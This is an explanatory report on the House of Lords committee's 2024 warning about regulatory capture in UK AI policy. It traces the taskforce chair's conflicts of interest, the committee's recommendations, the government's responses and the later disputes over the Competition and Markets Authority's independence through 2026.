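# The House of Lords warning on regulatory capture in UK AI policy

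## The 2023 inquiry and the questions about the taskforce chair

In February 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, warned of a "real and growing" risk of "regulatory capture" in government policy on artificial intelligence. Regulatory capture means that rules or policy come to serve the firms they concern instead of the public. The warning appeared in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The Committee had spent the second half of 2023 on an inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which learns from vast amounts of text and produces text in reply. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative peer, chaired the Committee.

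The warning mattered because private companies were doing most of the leading work on these models, and few officials could judge that work for themselves. The government therefore needed expertise from the industry, and the Committee wanted it to get that expertise with stronger safeguards. Its example was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with stakes in AI companies, whom the government made chair of its AI taskforce in June 2023. The Committee objected to how little the public could find out, but did not suggest that his investments had influenced policy.

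A Lords select committee can ask questions in public and publish its conclusions. The House appoints the Communications and Digital Committee in each session of Parliament to consider the media, digital and creative industries and to highlight areas of concern. For the language model inquiry, its members questioned 41 expert witnesses, read over 900 pages of written evidence and took advice from Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. They also wrote to ministers, officials and regulators, and published the letters. The government has undertaken to answer most committee reports within two months, according to the Committee's page *Reports, special reports and government responses*. The House may also debate a report. It debated this one on 21 November 2024, on a motion that the House "takes note" of it, which did not commit anyone to act (House of Lords, *Large Language Models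 and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). The Committee cannot change the law, direct a department or remove an appointee, and ministers can reject all its recommendations.

### What the Committee meant by regulatory capture

The Committee described three routes to capture. Firms may lobby for rules that suit them. Officials who lack technical know-how may come to rely on a narrow pool of private-sector experts when they write policy and standards. Or groupthink may set in, so that nobody systematically challenges the dominant view. On groupthink, the Committee cited parliamentary work on the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry, the official investigation into Britain's part in the Iraq war. Lobbying is deliberate, but the other two routes can lead honest people to produce rules that favour a few companies without noticing.

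Suppose Parliament required every developer of a language model to hold a safety licence, and the testing, paperwork and legal advice cost £3 million a year whatever the size of the firm. A developer with annual sales of £3 billion would spend 0.1% of its income on the licence. A start-up with £2 million in the bank could not afford it, and would have to close or give up its own model and rent one from the large developer. Either way, the large developer would have one less competitor, and it might gain a customer. It might have lobbied for the licence, but the same rule could have come about without lobbying. Officials who could not design a safety test might have asked the large developer's engineers how they ran theirs and copied the answer into the rules. Or everyone in the discussion might have assumed from the start that only a few big laboratories could handle the technology safely.

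The licence might also be a good idea. If small developers can release dangerous models, the public has a reason to want the test and accept less competition. The rule's wording is not enough to show whether it protects the public or results from capture. Anyone who suspects capture therefore has to look at how officials arrived at the rule, whom they consulted and what those people stood to gain. This is why the inquiry spent time on the taskforce chair's shareholdings.

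At the Committee's first hearing, on 12 September 2023, Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" in the contest between open and closed AI models (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Open models can be downloaded and modified by other people, who can use closed ones only through the developer's own service. Lawrence argued that the big technology companies had an interest in keeping things closed because they were dominant and did not want anyone to disrupt them. In the same sentence as his warning, he acknowledged that there were serious points about security and about bad actors getting hold of the models.

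### The government's AI bodies in 2023

During the same year the government was reorganising how it took advice on AI. On 29 March 2023 it published a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) promising a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation, and announced a new expert taskforce the same day. On 24 April it gave the taskforce £100 million and named it the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many different uses. Much of its brief at that stage concerned industry. The taskforce was to speed up the UK's capability, secure "sovereign" capabilities and encourage the adoption of safe models. On 7 June the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety, and on 18 June the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) named Hogarth as the taskforce's chair.

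On 7 July DSIT announced that it had disbanded the AI Council, a group of outside experts that had advised ministers since 2019. The Committee's inquiry began the same day, going by the dates in *Large language models*, UK Parliament's index of the inquiry's papers. In September the government also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on the responsible use of data and AI, though the centre itself continued.

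By then the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and had its own board. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a notice from the technology industry's trade association, lists among the board's members Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; and, as vice-chair, Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit. At the September hearing Baroness Harding of Winscombe observed that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience, saying he had been in the job for 11 weeks and would be announcing more members. He pointed out that the board included a practising GP, Helen Stokes-Lampard. He said the taskforce had started with national security because delay there could have serious consequences, and that it would address wider questions later.

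Hogarth told the Committee that the taskforce's core objective was "state capacity". He thought companies had been earnest in assessing the safety of their own models, but he did not think the country could go on letting them mark their own homework. When he arrived, DSIT had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to become the Secretary of State's special adviser. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had ten experts in the most advanced systems, and it was competing for staff with firms that offered ten times the pay. If officials risk capture because they depend on private experts, employing experts directly is an obvious remedy, but the government had to find those experts, and the person to lead them, in and around the industry they would be assessing.

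On 26 October Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the summit took place at Bletchley Park at the start of November. The Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, stressed in a letter to Stowell, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it the job of testing advanced models, doing safety research and sharing information, with companies taking part in that exchange voluntarily. It would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. This limits what a conflicted chair could do, but only partly, because DSIT also intended the institute's research to inform policymaking and to supply technical tools for regulation, which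 would make it, in the Committee's terms, part of the pool of expertise on which officials relied.

### Why the minister said the older bodies had gone

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, gave evidence on 28 November, in the inquiry's last public hearing. According to the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Stowell asked him about a suggestion that ministers had set up the taskforce because the AI Council had failed to alert them to how fast the technology was moving. Camrose rejected this, saying that the members had reached the end of their agreed terms and that the problem was the structure and "by no means the people on it". He said that quarterly meetings had kept the department busy preparing for the next one or responding to the last, and that DSIT could now consult a pool of experts, including former council members, individually or together as needed.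 He gave much the same reasons for ending the ethics centre's board.

Stowell returned to the point later in the session. Dame Wendy Hall, an earlier witness, had told the Committee that the council wrote to the responsible minister in 2022, which did not fit the idea that it had neglected its duties. Camrose agreed that it would be unfair to say the council had failed to keep the government informed, and called it "unfortunate" that anyone had got that impression.

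His explanation is plausible as far as speed goes, but he did not discuss who decides when advice is given. A council with fixed members meets whether or not officials want to hear from it, and it can write to a minister uninvited, as Hall said this one had done. Experts in a pool give advice when somebody in the department asks them. A pool could well draw on a wider range of people than the council did, but it also lets officials choose their own critics, which is a real loss if the worry is groupthink. However, Sam Cannicott, one of the officials beside Camrose, said that a couple of former members of the ethics centre's board were now closely involved with AISI, including Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the societal harms of AI.

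Stowell also asked Camrose what arrangements his department had to avoid capture by the industry. He replied that the government would not have done a good job if the companies that succeeded in AI were simply the ones that had succeeded before. He then talked about skills, access to computing power and public trust in AI, which might all help small firms but do not constrain how officials take advice.

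### The letters about Hogarth's investments

Hogarth was a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, according to the declaration that the UK government later published. The Committee noted that he and the firm had invested extensively in businesses close to the policy area he was to lead. DSIT had addressed this in the notes for journalists in its June press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). Hogarth had agreed to several steps to manage conflicts of interest, including "divestments of personal holdings in companies building foundation models or foundation model safety ...". DSIT said it was putting these measures in place "from the start of his role" and would make regular checks as the taskforce's work developed. It did not name any company or give a deadline for the sales.

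At the September hearing, Stowell thanked Hogarth for taking on a public role and said that conflicts were inevitable when someone came in from industry. She asked how he was managing his, particularly those involving the business that was still investing in start-ups. Hogarth said that his investments had been his biggest worry about accepting the role. He had gone through every investment he had made with Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant). They worked out which ones fell within the taskforce's scope and agreed on mitigations such as divestment. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in the arrangement, since the job was unpaid and the shares were valuable.

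Hogarth was candid about the shares he already owned, but he did not really address the other part of Stowell's question, since selling old holdings does not affect what an investor's firm buys next. Stowell said she might write to the Secretary of State to suggest publishing the steps, for Hogarth's protection as much as anyone's. Hogarth welcomed the idea, but said the way he was handling the sales was a reason to wait until they were complete.

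Ten days later, on 22 September, Stowell wrote to Munby instead. *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2023) requested further information on what DSIT had done about Hogarth's potential conflicts. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she had carried out a full review and that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures they had agreed. She would not publish the statement because it was "commercially sensitive", but she offered a summary. She said the taskforce followed the same conflict of interest procedures as the rest of DSIT, including the standard rules on the jobs people take after they leave. She and Hogarth had gone through his "direct and indirect holdings" in detail, and the mitigation for each depended on the nature of the business and the holding. Regular checks would continue, and she was willing to meet Stowell to discuss it further.

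This was more than DSIT had said in June. The mention of indirect holdings suggests that the review went beyond shares in Hogarth's own name, and the further checks might catch new investments. But Munby still did not say which kinds of mitigation applied to which kinds of company, or how many mitigations were complete. Four months after the appointment, she wrote that she and Hogarth "are putting in place" the measures. That need not contradict the June press release, because recusal from decisions that affect one's own interests can begin on the first day, while shares in private companies may take months to sell.

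There is a decent case for keeping such sales confidential until they are complete, because buyers who know that an owner has to sell will offer less. Hogarth's remark about waiting seems to rest on similar reasoning. The case is much weaker once the shares are sold, and it never applied to a general description of the measures that left out company names. Munby did not say in the letter when DSIT would publish either the full details or such a description.

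The conversation continued in private, and at the hearing with Camrose on 28 November, Stowell said she was grateful for the permanent secretary's engagement and for the "ongoing dialogue" between them. Two days later she publicly restated her position in a second *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2023). The Committee later cited that letter for its view that more openness at the outset would help answer questions about the integrity of the government's AI work, and would let people entering public life speak about their finances directly and with confidence. When the Committee's report came out in February 2024, DSIT had still not set a deadline for confirming that the mitigations were complete, and it did not publish *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) until that October.

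## The February 2024 report and the dispute over its argument

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on 2 February 2024. It put the warning about regulatory capture in a chapter on open and closed models because it thought the danger came from commercial competition as well as from officials' lack of expertise. The argument runs from paragraph 29, on the state of the market, to paragraph 57, on what the public should know about advisers' interests. Hogarth's shareholdings come up near the end.

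### How the Committee reached its warning

The Committee wrote that closed models came from a small number of laboratories: OpenAI, backed by Microsoft; Anthropic, which had relationships with Amazon and Google; and Google DeepMind. Open models were cheaper, and other firms could examine and adapt them. But they lagged behind the best closed models across the full range of tests, and developers had fewer ways to recall a released open model that proved harmful.

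Each camp therefore stood to gain from different rules. If a law required developers to withdraw a faulty model within a day, OpenAI could switch off its service, but a developer of open models could not retrieve the copies that thousands of people had already downloaded and might be put out of business. An exemption for open models would instead favour their developers, and Getty Images, the picture agency, warned the Committee against leaving gaps of that kind. Both camps had organised by the end of 2023. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which advocated "open science".

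Officials had to judge between these camps without much technical knowledge of their own. A later chapter reported what regulators had told the Committee about their staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had no data scientists and no specialists in AI governance. The medicines regulator had two data scientists and one and a half posts in AI governance. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, but nobody dedicated to AI governance. Hogarth and Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, both argued for closer links with industry. The Committee agreed that the government should encourage them, but it feared that officials who depended on a few firms would write rules that kept new competitors out. Britain had a good deal to lose from such rules, since only 132 of its roughly 3,170 AI companies were large and 1,889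 were micro-businesses.

The evidence for the early steps of this argument is good, but the last step is a prediction. The Committee did not identify a British rule that had shut out a competitor, or an official who had given way to a firm, partly because the government was still relying on non-statutory principles and there were few AI rules to inspect. The one case it worked through was Hogarth's, where it found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. When the Committee called the risk "real and growing", it was describing conditions that make capture more likely. On conflicts of interest, it claimed only that the perception of a conflict could damage confidence in the government's work, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

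### What the Committee recommended

The Committee asked the government to:

- make market competition an explicit policy objective, without backing open models at the expense of closed ones or the reverse, and ensure that regulation does not stifle providers of low-risk open models;
- work with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, to keep competition in foundation models under close review;
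- strengthen governance in DSIT and the regulators against inadvertent capture and groupthink, in internal policy work, in dealings with industry and in decisions to commission outside advice;
- give more high-level information about the types of mitigation it is arranging for people in high-profile AI roles, and confirm publicly within six months of an appointment that the mitigations are complete;
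- expand secondments from industry, academia and civil society, with the same safeguards, and appoint a balanced group of advisers to AISI with expertise beyond security, including ethicists and social scientists.

The Committee listed several options for strengthening governance. Officials could use metrics to evaluate how new policies and standards affect competition. They could make red teaming (attacking a proposal as an adversary would), other systematic challenge and outside critique part of policy work. They could also receive more technical training and publish proposed technical standards or benchmarks for consultation. Because these were only options, a government could accept the recommendation without adopting any of them.

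The competition metrics look the most useful of the four. It would be enough to show that a rule would drive out small developers and then ask whether the public got enough safety in return, without having to prove that a firm had lobbied for the rule or that an official had been too trusting. Training addresses the source of dependence, but slowly. Consultation exposes a standard that one company has drafted to suit itself, but companies with large policy teams are the best placed to reply. Secondments from industry are risky because they put more people with industry employers into policy jobs, which is presumably why the Committee attached safeguards to them.

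The six-month deadline was the most precise recommendation. Had it been in force, DSIT would have had to confirm Hogarth's mitigations by mid-December 2023, before the Committee reported. The government's reply did not satisfy Stowell, who complained of a lack of action on both competition and capture, according to Computer Weekly.

### The witnesses and their interests

The Committee wrote of "mounting concern" about capture and cited evidence from four witnesses: Neil Lawrence, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenUK and NquiringMinds. The last three had something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told the Committee that large AI businesses must not be allowed to set up a "government-protected cartel" on the strength of "speculative claims of AI risk". OpenUK represents the open technology industry, and NquiringMinds is a technology company. In *How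 Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of capture in American AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) questioned the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, and included all three among their examples.

The recommendation on competition also had a commercial source. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which develops open models, appeared beside Hogarth and Lawrence at the Committee's first hearing. He said that weak protection of digital competition in the past had left "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers", and he wanted the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The Committee used very similar wording, but it dropped "open innovation", the part that would have helped Stability AI most directly, and added that the government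 should not favour open models over closed ones. The recommendation also had support from the CMA, which had no commercial interest and had concluded that a healthy market would need both open and closed models at the frontier.

An interested witness can still be right, and a firm that fears exclusion from a market has good reason to watch for rules that would exclude it. The closed developers had interests too. Microsoft and Google said they generally supported open technology but thought powerful open models posed such serious security risks that more guardrails were necessary. The Committee acknowledged that stakeholders' interests had partly shaped the arguments on both sides. But three of the four witnesses behind the "mounting concern" would benefit from lighter rules for newcomers, so the number of people voicing it is rather weak evidence that it is justified.

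Lawrence is a better witness. He is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, a chair named after a leading developer of closed models. Any bias from that association would probably favour closed models, but he argued for open ones, saying that open-source software had enabled companies such as Google to compete with Microsoft in the early days of the internet. The Committee also quoted the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The Institute has no AI product of its own, though it does have a settled view of large firms. It feared that the leading established firms would "convert their economic heft into regulatory influence". Both witnesses offered informed opinions about companies' incentives, but neither supplied a case in which a British official had done what a company wanted.

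### Does fear of catastrophe serve the incumbents?

Much of the dispute concerned AI safety. The Committee reported a worry that people focused on catastrophic risk were dominating the debate, and that many of them had developed the models themselves. Critics drew two conclusions from this that are hard to reconcile. Some said that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from copyright, bias and unreliable products, so large companies face too little regulation of what they already do. Others, including Andreessen Horowitz, said that it leads to too much regulation, which benefits large companies because only they can afford to comply with heavy safety rules.

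Some witnesses thought the government's approach was already unbalanced. The Open Data Institute, which works on access to data, told the Committee that big technology firms had largely shaped the narrow view of risk on the agenda at Bletchley Park. Dame Wendy Hall considered safety important but said the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The Committee largely agreed with her. It said concerns about existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, were exaggerated, and it wanted ministers to give more attention to innovation and near-term harms.

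Nathan Benaich, an AI investor who had given evidence to the inquiry, welcomed the report on the day it appeared. He described it in Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* as a call to reject "the safety panic + regulatory capture". That summary is one-sided, because the Committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions of pounds in damage. It judged such an event unlikely within three years but would not rule one out, and McLean had told it there were no agreed warning signs.

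Mandatory tests could protect incumbents. The Committee tried to avoid this by aiming the tests at the most dangerous models and asking for lighter treatment of low-risk open ones. Deciding which models are dangerous still takes people who understand the most advanced systems. Moez Draief, the managing director of Mozilla.ai and an advocate of open models, told the Committee that work on commercial models often taught the skills that AI safety most needed. If he was right, the government would have to recruit from the industry or train its own people on comparable systems to build a competent safety body.

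Concern about AI risk also came from outside the companies, and not everyone at the companies shared it. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, said that existing security methods were ineffective. He did not think language models led directly to superintelligence, but could not say with any certainty that the missing pieces were more than 20 years away. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, which sells language models, saw no strong existential risk from them. The Committee observed that organisations may have an interest in playing risks down as well as up.

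Later papers have continued the argument in much the same terms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from perceived technological threats may expose it to capture, which the paper considers a subtler and more lasting danger. *Brainrot* (2026) revives the complaint about attention. It traces current safety priorities to corporate initiatives and technical research, and argues that they neglect addiction and the loss of human skills. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) maintains that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. The paper is also critical of central regulation, and argues that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, might try to capture an AI regulator too.

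The Committee found credible evidence of both immediate and longer-term risks, regardless of who gains from the safety agenda. The immediate risks were that language models would make existing malicious activity easier. Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation firm Logically, estimated that the Russian Internet Research Agency had spent at least $10 million on its campaign around the 2016 US election, and said that private individuals could now generate comparable material for $1,000. Among the less likely dangers, the Committee cited evidence that language models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers who were unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities. This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the whole safety agenda as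 a distraction, but whether a particular safety rule would favour incumbents still depends on what it requires and who can afford to comply.

### Research on how AI companies influence policy

The Committee relied mostly on opinion, and researchers have since tried to be more systematic. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024, around the time the Committee published its report. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Most were in the United States, only one was in the UK, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence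 over academic research in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine.

The experts mostly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all, unlike in the Committee's example. The use of policy to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews. One economist said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a leading model might cost a billion dollars. This is persuasive for frontier models, where cost already keeps most competitors out, but less so for small firms that adapt open models, which the Committee was also trying to protect. The Committee noted that some of those models cost only a few hundred dollars to train.

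Wei and colleagues also used a stricter definition than the Committee's, under which capture occurs only when industry influence causes a policy outcome against the public interest. Nothing in the Committee's report, including the Hogarth case, meets this definition. Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured either, although many disliked how much influence the industry had. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers cautioned against applying their results to other countries.

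Later work has relied more on public records. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed a US Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. Participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach examined how they used stories about AI's past and future to argue for particular kinds of governance. Agenda-setting would look like this in practice, though a witness list cannot show what the senators would have done had they heard from other people.

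*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest count. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and records 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles through their own reading, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three global AI summits. Ten of the instances involved the "revolving door", in which people move between public office and the companies it affects, and three of those ten were in the UK. In four of the ten, two in the US and two in the UK, the officials still owned a stake in a company while in office.

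These figures depend heavily on the readers' judgement and on the choice of articles. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They initially identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 and had none in common in 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected themselves, but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. Birhane and colleagues said they were not measuring how much capture occurs. Many of their mechanisms are things companies do or say, whether or not policy changes as a result, so Wei and colleagues would class them as attempts at influence.

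Even so, the two studies support similar conclusions. Birhane and colleagues found that the most common justification in the news was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape. They also reported that Andreessen Horowitz, which had warned the Lords about a cartel of large AI companies, had joined Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in forming an American political fund to promote "industry-friendly policies". Open and closed developers may compete over the details of regulation while agreeing that they want less of it.

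The Committee had advised against extensive legislation on language models, partly because it considered the risk of "inadvertently stifling innovation" too great. It may have been right, and companies' support for that argument does not make it wrong. But the competition metrics it proposed would be much more likely to reveal that a new rule would shut out small firms than that officials had weakened or abandoned a rule at the request of large ones. To detect that second kind of capture, the government would have to rely on outside critics and red teams.

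## The government's replies and its competition policy, 2024 to 2026

The government first told the media that it did "not accept" the findings of the Committee's report. Its formal response of 17 April 2024 was friendlier. In it, Donelan (2024) agreed with the Committee about how much language models would change the economy, but covered open models, competition and capture together in three paragraphs.

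On competition, she relied on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, then before Parliament, which would give the CMA tools to deal with serious competition problems in AI and other digital markets. On capture, she agreed that it was important to guard against conflicts of interest. Everyone joining AISI's Research Unit had to declare any conflicts, and DSIT would mitigate them under a process its permanent secretary had agreed. She did not mention groupthink, outside advice or the six-month deadline.

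Stowell (2024) replied on 2 May, the day the Committee published the government's response. She was disappointed that the government had not publicly committed to stronger governance against capture, which she said had to "go beyond declaring interests". She also wanted officials to consider competition whenever they designed or reviewed a policy or standard, and to let critics inside and outside government challenge the result. She was right that declarations are not enough, because an official who copies a large developer's safety test into the rules may have no interest to declare. The accompanying press notice, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, quoted only what she had written about copyright.

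Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that promoting competition and innovation in digital markets was already "one of the core policy objectives" of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. This nearly meets the recommendation, but the Committee had asked for an explicit aim in AI policy, and the plan covered digital regulation in general. She added that before legislating on AI, the government would need to consider whether new measures would unduly dampen competition. That check is useful, but officials can also favour large developers through technical standards and guidance, which need no legislation. The competition bill does not fill the gap either, because it covers the conduct of powerful firms and not the government's own rules. If Parliament required a safety licence that only large developers could afford, the CMA could advise against it but could not block it.

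On capture, Donelan wrote that DSIT had brought technical expertise into government "without compromising our impartiality". AISI had taken on 30 technical experts by April, which addresses the Committee's worry about dependence. But she also said the team had experience from leading AI companies, and she did not propose a red team or outside critic to challenge assumptions its members might have brought with them. She repeated that AISI "is not a regulator", though in the same paragraph she expected it to provide "foundational insights to our governance regime".

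She came closest to accepting a recommendation on AISI's staffing. The April response agreed that the institute needed a diverse range of skills and promised more experts on the social effects of technology. The other replies were weaker:

| Recommendation | Reply in April and May 2024 | Later action |
|---|---|---|
| Make competition an explicit aim of AI policy | Already a core aim of the Plan for Digital Regulation | The new government did not adopt it for AI in the November 2024 debate |
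| Keep foundation models under review with the CMA | The government would continue to work closely with the CMA | The CMA's new powers took effect in January 2025 |
| Strengthen governance against capture and groupthink | Staff joining AISI's Research Unit declare conflicts; in-house expertise is impartial | The new government offered no further safeguards in the debate |
| Describe mitigations publicly and confirm them within six months | No direct answer | DSIT published some senior figures' interests in October 2024 |

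### The Lords debate of November 2024

Labour won the general election in July 2024, so a different government answered when the House of Lords debated the report on 21 November. Stowell again warned of capture by established technology companies, in an area where officials would be "constantly playing catch-up" and would need outside business expertise. She welcomed DSIT's publication of senior figures' interests. Baroness Wheatcroft, another member of the Committee, thought its two most important recommendations were perhaps to avoid capture and not to waste time. Lord Kamall, who had also served on the inquiry, worried about "rent seeking", in which large firms lobby for rules that benefit them at other companies' expense.

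Stowell was also concerned that Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State at DSIT, had advocated treating technology companies like nation states. She accepted that Britain wanted their investment, but asked for an assurance that ministers would "deter bad behaviour by big tech companies, not defer to it". She again asked for open competition to be an explicit objective for AI.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, did not mention capture or Kyle's remark in his long reply. He said that innovation required fair and open competition, and referred to the legislation Donelan had cited, which had become law in May. Two governments had now told the Committee much the same thing, that they would leave competition to the CMA.

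Vallance was more definite about safety. He promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most advanced AI models", and said legislation would put AISI on a statutory footing. According to Baroness Healy, Kyle had said that turning AISI into an arm's-length body would give it some independence. That might have protected it from ministers' pressure for convenient findings, but it would still have needed the companies' cooperation to test their models. Vallance also said that the existing voluntary model was the correct one, rather than mandatory safety tests, so it was not clear what the binding requirements would make companies do.

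### The CMA's powers and its change of chair

The CMA's digital markets powers came into force on 1 January 2025. Six days later its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, explained them to the Communications and Digital Committee (*Competition and Markets Authority*, 2025). The CMA takes about nine months to investigate whether a firm has "strategic market status", which means substantial and entrenched power in a particular digital activity. If the firm does, the CMA can designate it and impose conduct requirements that apply to that firm alone. Suppose the owner of a phone's app store ranked its own AI assistant above a better one from a start-up. The CMA could designate the owner and require it to rank the two fairly. The start-up would have no new rules to comply with, whereas a general safety licence would apply to it too.

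Cardell saw AI as part of the work. Small developers needed data, computing power and technical expertise, and an established firm could use its strength in one of these to shut them out elsewhere. She planned to start two investigations in January, a week or two apart. Will Hayter, who ran the CMA's digital markets work, said the gap would spare small firms with an interest in both from facing two sets of deadlines at once. Stowell asked whether ministers were supporting the CMA, given that large companies might be pressing them about how it used the new law. Cardell said she had had "good discussions" with ministers, and that effective competition would itself bring investment and growth.

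Two weeks later, on 22 January, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, announced in *Competition and Markets Authority* (Reynolds, 2025) that Doug Gurr would become the CMA's interim chair after the resignation of Marcus Bokkerink. Gurr had formerly run Amazon's British business. Reynolds began his statement with the government's mission to drive growth and the Prime Minister's expectation that regulators would help. In Hansard's *Competition and Markets Authority Chairman* (2025), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called Bokkerink's departure a "sacking". Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee, later said that Bokkerink had been "effectively removed".

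The Lords Committee sent Reynolds its *Letter from the Chair to the Rt Hon Jonathan Reynolds MP* (2025) two days after his announcement. He replied on 10 February with the *Response to the Chair from Rt Hon Jonathan Reynolds MP* (2025). UK Parliament's *Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) lists both letters as part of the Committee's work on the regulator.

The government argued that Britain had too little business investment and that unpredictable regulators put investors off. Some people who finance small companies supported this view. Stowell told Cardell that an investor had complained to the Committee about the CMA intervening when British firms bought one another, which is one way for a start-up to grow. *Refining our competition regime*, a government consultation paper, later praised the CMA under Cardell and Gurr for having "emphatically answered" the government's call for regulators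 to do more for growth.

Many smaller technology firms and their allies wanted the CMA to do more about the largest companies. Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns for competition between web browsers and apps, criticised Cardell in *Why the CMA must enforce the DMCCA* for saying that competition should be "in service of national priorities". It also cited Bokkerink's suggestion that the CMA had effectively stopped enforcing the new Act against American technology giants. Businesses, industry bodies and civil society groups made a milder complaint in *An open letter to the UK Government* (2026), urging ministers and the CMA to implement the Act faster and more ambitiously.

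### Gurr's hearing for the permanent post

In February 2026 the government chose Gurr as its preferred candidate for permanent chair, and MPs questioned him on 24 February. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026), he had worked at Amazon from 2011 to 2020, the last four years as its UK country manager. He had sold all his Amazon shares when he became interim chair and no longer had any financial connection with the company. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, listed the times the CMA or its predecessor had looked into Amazon, including its partnership with Anthropic, which he considered minor. He was uneasy that someone who had been "essentially fighting them off" would now be in charge. Gurr replied that anyone with the experience needed for the job would have dealt with regulators, that the CMA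 had rigorous procedures for conflicts of interest, and that its chair did not necessarily take part in decisions on particular cases.

Byrne asked him what he would do if a company offered a large investment that would reduce competition. Gurr, who trained as a mathematician, called this a "constrained optimisation problem". He wanted as much business investment as possible, provided that it did not reduce competition or harm consumers. On that test, the CMA should welcome a foreign company that opens a laboratory and competes with British developers, but not one that buys those developers to remove them as competitors. The principle is reasonable, but many real cases are harder to judge. A cloud company might build data centres that start-ups need while making it expensive for them to switch providers, and the CMA would have to predict which effect would matter more.

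Joshua Reynolds, another Liberal Democrat MP, reminded Gurr that Bokkerink, when he left, had warned against the CMA becoming "vulnerable to short term expediency or vested interests". Gurr would not speak for his predecessor. He said that ministers should set the CMA's general priorities through a published "strategic steer", while independent experts decided individual cases, and that nobody had interfered in any decision during his year there. This division is sensible, and a public steer at least lets Parliament see what ministers have asked for. But a regulator that wants to avoid trouble with ministers can accept weaker promises from companies or investigate fewer of them without being instructed on any case.

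Byrne complained that the CMA had vetoed no mergers in 2025, for the first time since 2017, and had accepted "legally meaningless" commitments from Apple and Google on their mobile platforms. Gurr replied that the CMA had blocked one merger in 2024 and one already in 2026, and that such small numbers were bound to vary. He was right that the merger figures prove little. The complaint about commitments was more serious, because the new Act allowed the CMA to impose binding requirements and it had chosen to accept commitments instead.

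Menon (2026), in *Curb antitrust enforcement risk, UK lawmakers say*, reported two days later that the MPs had found Gurr competent and independent enough for a full term. But they raised concerns about the hiring process and asked the government for "risk mitigation measures", including a statement that it expected "rigorous implementation" of the digital markets powers. The government replied on 24 March, according to the record of the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Secretary of State relating to the Committee's report* (2026). By 26 May the open letter's signatories were addressing Gurr as chair rather than interim chair.

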